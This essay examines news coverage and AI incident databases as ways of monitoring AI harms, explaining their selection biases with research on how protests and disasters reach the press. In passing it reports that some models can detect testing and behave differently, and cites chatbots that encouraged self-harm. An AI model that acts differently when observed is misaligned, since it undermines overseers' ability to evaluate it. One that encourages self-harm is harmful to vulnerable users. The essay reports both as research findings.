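# Journalism as a monitoring channel for AI harms, and its selection biases

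## How an AI harm reaches the public record

Journalism is one of the main ways the public learns that an AI system has harmed someone. A reporter writes about a robotaxi that struck a cyclist, or a man police arrested because of a false face-recognition match. Volunteers and software gather these articles into public catalogues, and researchers, officials and other reporters count the entries. They rely on these counts because there is little other data. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, found that as of May 2026 the legal duties to report AI incidents were narrow, and that the vast majority of AI systems in use fell outside any reporting scheme. How well a count reflects the actual harm depends on how events come to be reported and catalogued.

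Collecting these reports is one form of post-deployment monitoring, which means watching what an AI system does, and what follows from it, once people are using it. Tests before release cannot replace this monitoring, because they happen in controlled settings and the same model can give different outputs to the same input. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards agency NIST, adds that some models can detect a test and may behave differently during it. The paper defines monitoring more narrowly, as measurements of the system and the components it directly interacts with, and leaves out social and economic indicators to keep the subject manageable. That definition would mostly exclude a newspaper investigation into what a scoring system did to a city's welfare claimants. News is largely about consequences, so the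 wider definition is more useful for judging the press.

### Incidents, hazards and diffuse harm

Two catalogues supply most of the incident counts. Volunteers contribute reports to the AI Incident Database (AIID), which human editors maintain under a US non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs the automated *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM). The two define "AI incident" slightly differently.

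The AIID defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system plays a part and somebody alleges harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) explains that the editors record what public sources claim and do not judge every claim themselves. An event counts as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. This includes a bank employee stopping a customer from sending money to a fraudster with a cloned voice, but usually not a robot detecting its own abnormal movement and shutting down.

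The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system led, directly or indirectly, to actual harm to health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to legally protected rights, or to property, communities or the environment. Near misses therefore don't count as incidents. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm but hasn't yet is called an AI hazard, which roughly corresponds to an "issue" in the AIID.

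These boundaries affect the totals. On 10 November 2026 the AIM logged a forecast by the head of Germany's employment agency, that AI might eliminate 800,000 jobs in the country over 15 years, as a hazard. It also logged the airline Qantas's plan to cut 850 jobs as an incident. Atherton and McGregor's guide, by contrast, sets a presumption against counting forecasts, general criticism of a product, or errors confined to testing as incidents.

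Both definitions best fit harm to a particular person on a particular day. Diffuse harm is spread thinly over many people or a long time, with no single event to report. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes effects distributed over thousands of people that may be impossible to observe in any one of them. Its example is YouTube's recommendation system, which allegedly showed more election-fraud videos to viewers who already doubted the election. It is hard to identify an individual viewer who was injured, though the recommendations may well have damaged the society those viewers live in.

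The AIID's editors have known about the problem for years. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) called their own definition of an incident "eventy" and reported a backlog of submissions that did not meet it. Two years later, Paeth and colleagues wrote that the database does index society-level harms, but that these are the hardest entries to analyse. The October 2026 guide seems stricter, or at least more explicit. If a source offers only aggregate risk or a statistical disparity, under the guide editors should file it as an issue until someone can identify the underlying incidents.

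### How the two databases are built

An AIID entry starts when somebody fills in a form with the link and text of a source, usually a news article but sometimes a court filing, an academic paper or a social media post. An editor then checks whether there is a specific event, whether an AI system can be identified, whether that system helped to cause the harm, whether the harm is real or at least a credible near miss, and whether the evidence is adequate. A source that passes either joins an existing incident or opens a new one. If a crash is already in the database, a second article about it, or a lawsuit a year later, adds a report to that incident and does not change the incident count.

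In spring 2026 the AIID held 1,460 incidents. According to Mengesha and colleagues, these came from 5,866 submissions, of which 123 named people sent 4,932 and an unknown number of anonymous contributors sent the other 934. The researchers learned that most contributors send in articles they happen to come across, and that some also run keyword alerts or searches.

Even 123 overstates how many hands shape the collection. The leaderboard on the AI Incident Database's *About* page credits the lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with 3,336 reports, about 57% of all submissions, and the page lists only two people as incident editors. What one person decides to look into therefore moves the numbers. Atherton is open about this. Between May and July 2026 the database gained 148 incidents, and at least fifteen of them concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident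 Roundup*, explains that stories about manipulated election videos led him to comb the local press and then work backwards in time, and he warns against taking such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurred. (The incidents were real news in Kosovo. Media elsewhere had largely ignored them, which is why he went looking.)

For the same reason, an incident can enter a database years after the press first reports it. The AI Incident Database's front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, lists the case of a Kansas police lieutenant who used a licence-plate reader system to follow his estranged wife. A local television station ran the story in October 2022, but the case wasn't added to the database until September 2026.

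No human chooses what enters the AIM. The process, as the OECD sets it out, runs daily:

1. Event Registry, a commercial news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day, groups articles about the same happening into an "event" and tags it with concepts. The AIM takes only the events with AI-related tags, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model discards events that look irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, working from a summary.
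3. Language models then classify each article separately from its content, and the event takes the most common label among its articles.
4. Another model writes the title, summary and details from three articles, with preference for the highest-ranked outlets in their countries.
5. Software compares the summary with those already in the AIM and picks out the ten closest. A language model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. If it doesn't, the AIM gains an entry.

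The AIM includes only events with AI-related tags, so an article about a refused loan that never mentions an algorithm will probably not enter. In practice, the reporter must already have connected the harm to AI.

Prolonged coverage can also make one harm appear as several incidents. The pipeline gathers articles for up to four days after an event, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to appear as separate events. Coverage of a serious harm rarely ends that soon. A lawsuit, a settlement and a long feature on the trend may follow the first report, and each can become its own incident. The filters also let through what Mengesha and colleagues call composite narratives, articles that describe a pattern and no particular event. In their search for cases of chatbots and self-harm, they found 77 matching AIM entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they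 removed duplicates and composites.

Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the AIM, a total of 14,530 entries. By 12 November 2026 the total was about 18,935. The OECD's methodology page gives the daily intake as both "around 10" and an average of 30, and growth since the spring has been much closer to 30. The monitor's front page is subtitled "Automated media discourse monitor", which fairly describes what the total measures.

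The two databases probably draw on much of the same press coverage, so a rise in some kind of harm in both is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent.

### Six filters

Mengesha and colleagues describe the path from a harm to a database entry as a funnel with six filters. The harm must be detectable (detection), and somebody must recognise it as a failure of AI (attribution). A record must be made and survive (recording), and it must reach a person who will report it (disclosure). Then a database must pick up the report (capture), and the report must fit that database's definition (scope).

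When a driverless car kills a pedestrian, the harm enters the public record almost automatically, because there is a body, a police file, a vehicle with a company's name on the door, and a regulator who opens an investigation. A harm can go unrecorded when a credit-scoring model marks down everyone in certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. Applicants see only a refusal, not the model behind it. Nobody affected can afford to pursue the matter, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone having identified the pattern. Other cases fall between these extremes, such as algorithmic bias that comes out through litigation, where a record exists but attribution or disclosure is slow and uncertain.

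Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count mixes up three quantities, and it helps to write them as a product:

*recorded cases = exposure × harm rate × reporting probability*

Exposure is the opportunity for harm to occur, in whatever unit suits the case: users, conversations, miles driven. The harm rate is harm per unit of exposure, so exposure times harm rate gives the number of harms that actually happened. The reporting probability is the chance that a harm which happened ends up in the record. It equals the six chances of passing each filter, multiplied together, provided that each chance refers to the cases that got through the filters before it. The equation then holds by definition, as long as one counts each harm once. (An AIID entry can cover hundreds of instances and the AIM can hold several entries for one, so that takes some cleaning first.)

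The paper ranks types of incident as having a high, moderate or low chance of inclusion, but gives no numbers for the filters. The numbers below are invented to show the effect of multiplying them.

| Filter | Acute harm | Diffuse harm |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Attribution | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Recording | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Disclosure | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Capture | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Scope | 0.9 | 0.5 |
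| **Reporting probability** | **about 42%** | **about 0.045%** |

With these values, 100 acute cases leave 42 records and 100,000 diffuse cases leave 45. Someone who read only the database would think the two problems were about the same size, although the diffuse one is a thousand times as common. No single figure in the right-hand column is extreme, since even the strictest filter lets through one case in ten.

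The table also suggests that most diffuse cases are lost before a database is involved. Of the 100,000 cases, 99,700 drop out in the first four filters. If database editors caught every remaining report and their definition excluded none, the total would rise from 45 to 300. Better cataloguing is worth having, but if the real numbers are anything like these, it can't recover many cases of a diffuse harm.

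### Reading a rise in the count

Using AIID figures, Booth (2026) reported in TIME that AI incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. More dangerous systems would produce a rise like that, but so would growing use of systems that are no more dangerous than before, more press interest in AI, or an editor with more time. If a newspaper series in the invented example taught people to recognise credit-scoring errors and so raised attribution from 0.1 to 0.2, the records of diffuse harm would double without any change in the harm itself.

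Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* notes that the true number is higher, which is surely right, but under-reporting distorts a trend only if the share of cases reported changes. If a database caught a steady 1% of cases, its count would rise and fall in proportion to the harm. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they compare one period with the next, since constant biases cancel out. But the probability that a case is reported has very likely changed as AI has become one of the biggest stories in the world. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that uses language models to reclassify AIID entries, and its results have appeared in TIME and in the 2026 World Disasters Report. Coverage of such counts, which are themselves built from news, may prompt more reporters to look for incidents.

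The OECD notes on the AIM's front page that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This partly corrects for the growth in press attention, but it doesn't give a harm rate, because the number of AI stories doesn't measure how much people use AI.

Comparisons between companies or countries have the same problem, since exposure and the probability of reporting both vary between them. Atherton and McGregor ask researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible figure for exposure and an account of the coverage bias. They add that a lack of records is not evidence that a country or sector has no incidents.

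Mengesha and colleagues draw one firm number from the databases, the recorded total, which they treat as a lower bound on the true harm. Taken literally, this is a bit too strong, because AIID entries are allegations and the AIM counts some events several times. The researchers acknowledge the overcounting but argue that under-reporting is severe enough for the total to remain a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. That is probably right for diffuse harms, which rarely reach the databases. For a few heavily covered kinds of event in the AIM, though, the duplicates could well outnumber the missing cases.

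## What counts of news reports show

The totals in these databases are a poor guide to how much harm AI does, but the mix of entries could still be informative. If deepfakes make up a larger share of entries than before, either the world or what reporters write about has changed. Researchers study the mix with content analysis, sorting texts into categories and counting the texts in each.

The OECD working paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (February 2026) sorts the AIM's media reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and tracks each theme's share of the coverage over time. The share is growing for some themes and shrinking for others, and for some it rises and falls.

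A theme's share of entries can shrink while the number of stories about it grows. That could be happening here because the total is growing so fast. In 2025 the OECD's AIM was adding about 330 incident reports a month, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. By late 2026 it was adding some 950 entries a month, including hazards. Hazards made up a little over a third of entries in the spring, so if the 2025 figure leaves them out, the comparable rate is now around 600, still nearly double. If the total doubled while a theme fell from 12% to 8% of entries, that theme would have a third more entries than before.

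Some of the growth may come from a change in how the OECD's AIM detects incidents. The method changed in November 2024, and the OECD's *Event Registry data* page describes the earlier one. Unless the OECD has also run the new method on the old articles, any series that starts in 2022 combines counts from both methods, and a theme that the new method detects better will seem to become more common.

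The rise also looks less dramatic relative to AI news as a whole. At a conference in January, the OECD (2026) reported that incidents were increasing in number but stable as a share of all the AI-related events its system detects. (On the AIM's front page, the OECD describes the share as falling.) A stable share is consistent with journalists writing more about AI in general, but also with AI use, AI harm and AI news all growing together.

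Reports on a theme might also decline because its events have stopped being news. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, describes two opposing biases in the AIID. Public attention to AI brings in more reports, but each incident may attract less coverage as the systems become routine. The paper suggests that the second effect is much larger, though this is a judgement and not a measurement. Self-driving cars are one of the few subjects where anyone can check this, because companies file crash reports regardless of news coverage.

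The closest equivalent to the OECD's study for the AIID is a student project, *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024), which used software to group the database's reports by text similarity. Reports from 2015 and 2016 were few and mostly about robots, self-driving cars, and racist or sexist search results. By 2019 the focus had moved from robot mishaps, which hurt few people, to systems with wide social effects, such as predictive policing. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, chatbots, deepfakes and image generators became the main subjects. Self-driving cars formed a clear cluster throughout.

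This is a plausible history of what the press found interesting, but some of its features come from the database. The students attribute a dip in reports in 2022 to a gap in data collection. A dense cluster also doesn't necessarily mean heavy coverage. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), the AIID's designers hoped the number of reports on an incident would indicate how much interest it had aroused, but a single prolific contributor often submits many reports on the same incident.

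### Harm in AI news more generally

A database's definition filters what the press writes about AI harm, so seeing the unfiltered coverage requires looking at the news itself. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) did this for six countries.

The researchers searched GDELT, an open index of world news, for English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 that contained any of 40 AI-related keywords. After they removed press-release sites and aggregators, 178,172 links remained. Their software could retrieve only 31,252 of these articles, or 17.5%, because the rest were no longer online or were behind paywalls and sign-up pages. They then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to pick out the articles that described an effect of AI, summarise each negative effect in a sentence, and assign each summary to one of seven categories from the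 MIT AI Risk Repository, which merges 56 earlier lists of AI risks. This produced 36,793 negative impacts from 12,385 articles.

The table gives the percentage of each country's articles that mention a category. One article can appear in several rows.

| Category | US | UK | India | Australia | Israel | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 37.3 | 36.8 | 28.9 | 34.5 | 25.1 | 44.6 |
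| Malicious actors and misuse | 31.1 | 38.0 | 34.5 | 38.6 | 34.9 | 32.5 |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 20.2 | 21.2 | 15.5 | 20.5 | 25.9 | 24.2 |
| Misinformation | 19.5 | 18.4 | 16.4 | 21.9 | 15.4 | 18.9 |

Human-computer interaction was the least common category, at 9.3% of articles overall. It covers people relying too heavily on AI, using it unsafely, and losing control over their own decisions. I would trust this figure least, because the model was worse at recognising this category than any other. It scored 0.76, against an average of 0.90, on a scale where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms. The sample also stops in October 2024, before much of the coverage of chatbots and suicide.

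For US outlets, the researchers also compared coverage by political leaning. Right-leaning outlets mentioned socioeconomic and environmental harm in 25.7% of their articles, compared with 35% to 40% for the other groups. They mentioned discrimination and toxicity in 36.1%, compared with 24.9% for left-leaning outlets, but the two groups reported different complaints in that category. Right-leaning outlets wrote about Google's Gemini portraying America's founding fathers as people of colour, and about chatbots skewed against conservatives. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage algorithms that discriminated against applicants of colour, and about a false face-recognition match that led police to arrest a woman who was eight months pregnant. Right-leaning outlets published only 5.8% of the US articles, or about 460, so a few newsrooms that published many of them could account for much of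 the difference.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a companion study, covers 27 countries. It used the same news index and the same months as the six-country study, so its results overlap with the earlier ones and don't independently confirm them. It found 47,731 negative impacts in 16,312 articles. Of these articles, 50.6% mentioned risks the study classes as societal, chiefly economic harm (25.3%) and deception or manipulation (18.5%). Legal and rights-related risks appeared in 32.9%, cognitive risks such as over-reliance and damage to mental health in 14.2%, content safety risks in 8.3%, existential risks in 7.2% and environmental risks in 1.9%.

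The first two categories were the most common in every region, though the share of articles on societal risks ranged from 43.0% in the Middle East to 55.6% in Africa. The sample has no Latin American outlets. The sorting was also less accurate than in the six-country study, with GPT-4o scoring 0.60 on the same scale. The researchers kept only the six of twelve categories in which GPT-4o found at least 70% of the cases that human coders found.

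The rankings in the two studies depend heavily on how harms are grouped. "Socioeconomic and environmental" harm is near the top of the six-country list, but environmental harm accounts for under 2% of the larger sample, so the high rank must come almost entirely from socioeconomic harm. Privacy is second from last in one study but part of the second most covered category in the other, because that study groups it with discrimination and copyright.

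Even the share of AI news that concerns harm is uncertain. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024), in *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies*, found negative impacts in 19.1% of 91,930 English-language articles. In their two later studies, which used much the same keywords, the share works out to 38% and 40% of the articles they retrieved. Differences in which outlets they chose and what they counted as a mention could probably produce a gap that large without any change in the news.

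News coverage is nonetheless good at revealing kinds of harm that official lists leave out. The 27-country study began with a taxonomy based on government and company policies, and the researchers had to add 16 categories to fit what they found in the press, including over-reliance, environmental damage and harm to mental health. A single credible article is enough to show that a category is missing, but showing how common the harm is takes far more evidence.

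### From theme to incident

These studies suggest that the press covers diffuse harm. A quarter of the harm-related articles in the 27-country sample mention economic risks, most of which fall on large groups of people. But an article about automation and inequality seldom describes an event that a database can count.

In its entries for early December 2026, the OECD's monitor, the AIM, lists Bill Gates's warning to Congress about lost jobs and cyberattacks as a hazard, along with a warning of human extinction from Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic. Both concern enormous harm, but neither adds to the incident count. Other broad harms are counted, but each as a single incident. AI-assisted fraud across Brazil, with estimated losses of up to 57.8 billion reais a year, counts as one incident, the same as a South Korean pupil's use of a hidden camera and AI to cheat in school exams.

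Mengesha and colleagues ran into the same problem when they searched the AIID for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. Matching entries rose sixfold, from two in 2024 to twelve in 2025, but the number of harmful conversations they represented, as estimated by the researchers' software, rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Six of the twelve entries were individual cases, three were safety tests, and three were composite articles, one of them about a statement from OpenAI on its users.

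Cleaning the data makes the incident count more consistent but removes many of the broad stories. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined the AIID, the AIM and the AIAAIC Repository, a public database that also collects controversies about algorithms and automation. It checked whether each AIM entry described harm that had occurred and that an AI system had contributed to, and merged duplicates. This left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026, of which 6,129 came from the AIM. The AIM already held 14,530 entries by the spring, so well over half of them either failed the check or were merged with another record. The hazards removed included many of the warnings about work and society.

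A broad harm is more likely to be recorded as an incident if somebody has measured it and can name the victims. One of Allmendinger and colleagues' examples is a change to Google's search algorithms in November 2024 that cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. The damage to press freedom is diffuse, but the sites were identifiable and had figures for their losses, unlike the people who saw less independent news.

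Data on harm to children show in more detail which harms get reported. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 incidents in which an AI system harmed a minor or credibly threatened to, 1,143 of them from the AIM. Two people coded each incident by hand. About a third involved sexualised depictions (316) or sexual exploitation (131). Another 79 involved addiction or compulsive use, 69 self-harm and 66 deteriorating health. The codebook also had a category for desensitisation, but no incidents were assigned to it.

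In one well-known case, a fourteen-year-old in the US died by suicide after months in an intense relationship with a chatbot character. The researchers coded the harm as loss of life and recorded the months of attachment under the cause, as over-reliance or misleadingly human-like design. That coding is reasonable, but a child who came out of the same months of attachment lonelier, or further behind at school, would probably never have appeared in the data, because there was no single event to report.

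Jiao and colleagues warn against reading their ranking as evidence that sexualisation outweighs dependency or subtle persuasion, which build up in private and rarely produce anything to report. The formula for recorded cases shows why. For any two harms, A and B:

*recorded A ÷ recorded B = (actual A ÷ actual B) × (reporting probability of A ÷ reporting probability of B)*

The collection has four times as many incidents of sexualised depiction as of compulsive use. Suppose, for illustration, that a case of sexualised depiction is 40 times as likely to enter the collection, because it involves an image, a school and often a police investigation. Compulsive use would then be ten times as common in reality. If the two were equally likely to enter, sexualised depiction would be four times as common. Both scenarios produce the same counts, so the counts alone can't show which harm is more common.

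Human judgement adds a smaller uncertainty. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the coders reached 0.73 on types of harm and 0.67 on causes, both below the usual threshold of 0.80 for firm conclusions. More careful coding could fix this, but it would not reduce the uncertainty in the reporting probabilities, which concern children who are not in the collection.

### Whose harms enter the count

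The probability that an incident is reported also differs between places. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, reviewed the AIID and the AIAAIC Repository in May 2024. The US accounted for 46.9% of the AIAAIC's 905 incidents, the UK for 6.5%, China for 5.9% and India for 2.3%. The AIID had no field for country, but the outlets that supplied most of its reports were the Guardian, the Verge, the New York Times, the Washington Post, Wired, Vice, Reuters and the BBC, which all publish in English.

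Language explains only part of this. In the 2024 study by Allaham and colleagues, Indian outlets produced 24% of the English-language articles about AI, and American outlets 40%. India's share of the news was about ten times its share of the AIAAIC's incidents, while the two American shares were fairly close. Indian outlets may report less on specific failures, or the people who submit incidents may not read Indian newspapers. India may also have had fewer harms, but the counts can be explained without assuming so.

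The tone of a country's press also affects how many AI harms it reports. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) compares AI news across regions and finds that North American stories emphasise caution more strongly than innovation or collaboration. This pattern is closely associated with the region's general tendency towards negative news. By contrast, *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, cites a content analysis that found almost no discussion of risk in Chinese state-aligned media. Even if a database translated every article from such outlets, it would still contain few incidents from them.

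For some harms, the useful detail is in local coverage. According to the AI Incident Database's roundup for February to April (2026), many deepfake scams follow a template that works across borders but rely on somebody familiar to the local audience. An English-language summary might record that fraudsters faked a celebrity's endorsement but omit why people believed it. The OECD plans to let people submit incidents directly to the AIM and to add court rulings and regulators' decisions. These sources could bring in cases that no newspaper covered, although courts and regulators are also unevenly distributed.

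The counts skew just as visibly towards big companies. In Agarwal and Nene's snapshot of the AIID, Tesla had deployed the system in 39 of the 657 incidents, Facebook in 36, Google in 28, Amazon in 21, OpenAI in 20 and the robotaxi firm Cruise in 12. Together these six companies account for nearly a quarter of the database. Part of the skew surely reflects how many people use these companies' systems, since Facebook and Google serve billions. Name recognition probably contributes too, because a reporter can more easily persuade an editor to run a story about Tesla than one about a supplier of hiring software that readers have never heard of.

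Companies do little to correct the imbalance. Allmendinger and colleagues examined 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the US securities regulator, and found that the companies had disclosed fewer than 2% of them in those reports. The public record of the rest depended on someone outside the company noticing the harm and thinking it worth writing about.

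## Why some events become news and others do not

Editors have room for only a small part of what happens each day. Researchers have studied since at least the 1960s how editors choose, and they call the features that make an event newsworthy its *news values*. Most of the evidence comes from protests, disasters and deaths, not from AI. Independent counts of these events exist, so researchers can work out what the press left out.

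### News values

*The Structure of Foreign News* (Galtung and Ruge, 1965) proposed the best-known list of factors that make events news, twelve in all, and studied how four Norwegian newspapers covered crises in Congo, Cuba and Cyprus. Frequency, or how well the time an event takes fits the publishing schedule, matters most for AI. A murder fits a daily newspaper because it happens between one issue and the next. A dam takes years to build, so newspapers ignore the construction and report the opening. Diffuse harm also builds up slowly, but it has no event like the opening for newspapers to report.

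Seven other factors are the size of the event, its clarity, its closeness to the audience, its fit with what people expect or want, surprise, whether the story is already running, and the balance of the day's news. The other four factors, which Galtung and Ruge thought were more specific to Western culture, are elite countries, elite people, individuals, and bad outcomes. They also suggested that an event is more likely to become news if it satisfies more of the factors, that strength in one can make up for weakness in another, and that an event that satisfies almost none will not become news.

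Harcup and O'Neill (2016), in *What is News?*, updated the list by analysing stories in the British media. They kept several of the old factors, such as surprise, bad news, magnitude and the power elite. Their other values include conflict, drama, celebrity, exclusivity, strong pictures or sound, how likely people are to share a story, and the news organisation's own agenda.

Neither pair of researchers was writing about AI, so the examples in this table are a matter of judgement.

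| News value | AI harms it favours | AI harms it penalises |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | A crash, an arrest, a sudden outage | Slow loss of skills, growing dependence on a chatbot |
| Clarity | A fake video of a named politician | A hiring model that marks some applicants down slightly |
| An individual to write about | A death, a wrongful arrest | A small loss for each of a million borrowers |
| Surprise | The first failure of its kind | The hundredth |
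| Elite people and countries | Deepfakes of celebrities, failures at famous firms | Failures at obscure suppliers, harm in poor countries |
| Magnitude | A huge data leak, mass layoffs | Many small harms that nobody has added up |
| Pictures and shareability | Robotaxi crashes, offensive generated images | Errors in a score or a database |
| Conflict | A lawsuit, a strike, a public row | Harm that the victims don't know about |

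A pattern similar to the one in the row on elites appears in foreign news. Galtung (2020) later wrote that people in poor countries get into the news through earthquakes, coups and wars, while elite people in elite countries can get into the news by having a baby.

Reporters have some influence over how newsworthy an event becomes, which a list like this can obscure. Bednarek and Caple (2017), in *Delving into the Discourse*, point out that Galtung and Ruge treated an event as either possessing a factor or not. But a reporter can spend a month finding a family that a skewed credit model turned down, and then report the harm through that family's story. Harm that scores badly in the table can therefore still become news if someone funds the reporting.

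The lists also have a weakness as evidence, because researchers usually derive news values from published stories and never see the events that editors turned down. *How Events Enter the Public Sphere* (Oliver and Myers, 1999) reviewed the research and found that comparisons with outside records consistently supported only one claim, that the press is more likely to cover bigger events, meaning those that involve more people, last longer or cause more disruption.

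### Protests the press left out

*Images of Protest* (McCarthy, McPhail and Smith, 1996) compared police records of 3,065 demonstrations in Washington in 1982 and 1991 with reports in the Washington Post, the New York Times and three national television networks. According to Wouters, in *From the Street to the Screen*, the Post covered 6.9% of the demonstrations, the New York Times 3.0% and television 2.1%.

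According to *Selektionskriterien in der Berichterstattung von Fernsehen und Zeitungen*, a German article apparently based on the same records, over half of the missing protests had fewer than 25 participants. The two strongest predictors of coverage were a protest's size and the attention cycle, the period during which the press takes a strong interest in an issue before moving on. In 1991, a protest about the Gulf War was more likely to be covered than one on a subject that wasn't already in the news. Growing press interest in AI may similarly have made AI harms more likely to be reported.

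Oliver and Myers used police and permit records to identify 382 public events, not just protests, held in Madison, Wisconsin, in 1994. They then searched the city's two daily papers for any mention up to 15 days before or after each event. The papers covered 32% of the events. Events were more likely to be covered if they were large, involved conflict, took place in a central location or had a business sponsor. The papers covered all five commercial promotions but only one of the five vigils.

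The police logs also listed 76 fights involving ten or more people, which the researchers left out of the main analysis. They had found traces of only two in the press, though their search was not yet exhaustive. Most of the fights ended without an arrest, which probably left reporters with little to write about.

The Capital Times and the Wisconsin State Journal had different owners and politics, but both covered 99 of the 121 events that either reported. A reader of the Capital Times, the more liberal paper, would have found only five more events in the State Journal. An incident database may likewise gain little from adding more outlets of the same kind.

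Adding local papers to national ones helps more. In *All the Rioting That's Fit to Print*, Myers and Caniglia (2004) compared the New York Times and the Washington Post with newspapers across the US and found that the two national papers together had covered fewer than half of the riots of 1968 and 1969.

The police records were also incomplete, which makes coverage rates calculated from them less reliable. Oliver and Myers note that newspapers reported some events the police had not recorded, mostly events that were held indoors on private property or were small and peaceful.

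### Whether anyone can correct for the selection

These results started an argument among sociologists who use newspapers to count protests, and much of it applies to people who count AI incidents. *The Use of Newspaper Data in the Study of Collective Action* (Earl, Martin and colleagues, 2004) is fairly optimistic. It points out that a low coverage rate is not in itself a bias, since even a 5% sample would be fine if it were representative. It also concludes that newspapers get the basic facts of an event mostly right, and that the biases of national newspapers stay fairly constant over time.

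In *Where Do We Stand with Newspaper Data?* (2005), Ortiz, Myers and colleagues reviewed much of the same research and were more pessimistic. They argued that the biases vary too much between papers, places and years for the usual statistical corrections to work. The coverage rates that Wouters collected support this argument, at least for places. The share of protests that reached local newspapers ranged from 6.9% in Washington to 63% in a study of four Swiss cities. Differences in the kinds of protest and in the police records could explain part of that gap, but researchers still could not safely use one city's rate to correct another city's count.

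Much of the disagreement is about whether the biases are stable, and for AI they probably are not. Earl and colleagues argue that the studies may exaggerate the problem because they mostly examine places and periods in which protest had become routine and therefore less newsworthy. They expect fuller coverage where protest is more unusual. By the same logic, the press should cover an AI harm most fully while it is new and less as it becomes routine, so the probability that a case is reported would fall as the number of cases grew.

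Selective reporting can also mislead people about causes. Ortiz and colleagues explain that newspapers over-reported riots in cities with large Black populations, so a study based on those reports overestimates how strongly the size of a city's Black population predicted rioting. Reporters also favour famous companies, so a study of AI incident reports could wrongly conclude that well-known firms have more dangerous systems.

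Even when the press covers an event, the report may leave out most of what a monitor needs. Smith, McCarthy and colleagues (2001), in *From Protest to Agenda-Building*, examined 635 reports of the Washington protests. They classed 34% as mainly about the event, 24% as mainly about the issue behind it, and 41% as a mixture. Arrests, violence and counter-demonstrations made a report more likely to focus on the event. If the same holds for AI, the dramatic cases that reach the press most easily would give incident databases the least explanation of what went wrong in the system.

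### Disasters and competing news

In May 1999 a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people on the same day that a pupil shot and wounded six classmates at a school near Atlanta. US television news covered the shooting extensively and ignored the storm, and the US government sent no relief. A storm of similar size had struck India about a year earlier, when there was less other news. The networks covered that storm, and two days later the US ambassador declared it a disaster, which released aid.

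In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, Eisensee and Strömberg examined 5,212 natural disasters from 1968 to 2002. The evening news on the main US networks covered about 10% of them, and the US disaster office sent relief to 19%. A worse disaster attracts both news coverage and aid, so comparing covered disasters with the rest would not isolate the effect of coverage on relief. The economists therefore used two measures of how crowded the news was. These were the timing of the Olympic Games and "news pressure", the number of minutes a typical broadcast gave to its top three items. Neither has any obvious connection with how severe a disaster in another country is.

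Both measures affected coverage and relief:

- A disaster during the Olympics was about 5 percentage points less likely to make the news and 6 points less likely to receive relief.
- When the top three items took up an extra 2.4 minutes, the chance of coverage fell by 4 points and the chance of relief by 3.
- To have the same chance of relief as on an ordinary day, a disaster during the Olympics needed three times as many deaths.

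Coverage affected relief mainly in borderline cases, since catastrophes get aid with or without it and most small disasters get none either way. For disasters that made the news only when little else was happening, Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that coverage raised the chance of relief by around 70 percentage points, with a standard error of 25. They think the average effect across all disasters is unlikely to exceed 16 points.

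Competition from other news should also affect coverage of AI harms, especially moderately serious ones. It can distort a comparison between two months if only one of them had an election or a war. Over several years, much of the effect should average out, because the timing of harms doesn't depend on events like the Olympics.

News coverage systematically favors certain kinds of disaster. The networks covered around 30% of earthquakes and volcanic disasters but under 5% of epidemics, droughts and food shortages. After allowing for the country, the date and the number of people affected, Eisensee and Strömberg calculate that a food shortage had to kill 38,920 people for every person killed by a volcano to have the same chance of coverage. A disaster in Africa needed 45 times as many deaths as one in Europe. These ratios come from a statistical model, and the extreme ones shouldn't be taken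 too literally, but the raw coverage rates show the same pattern.

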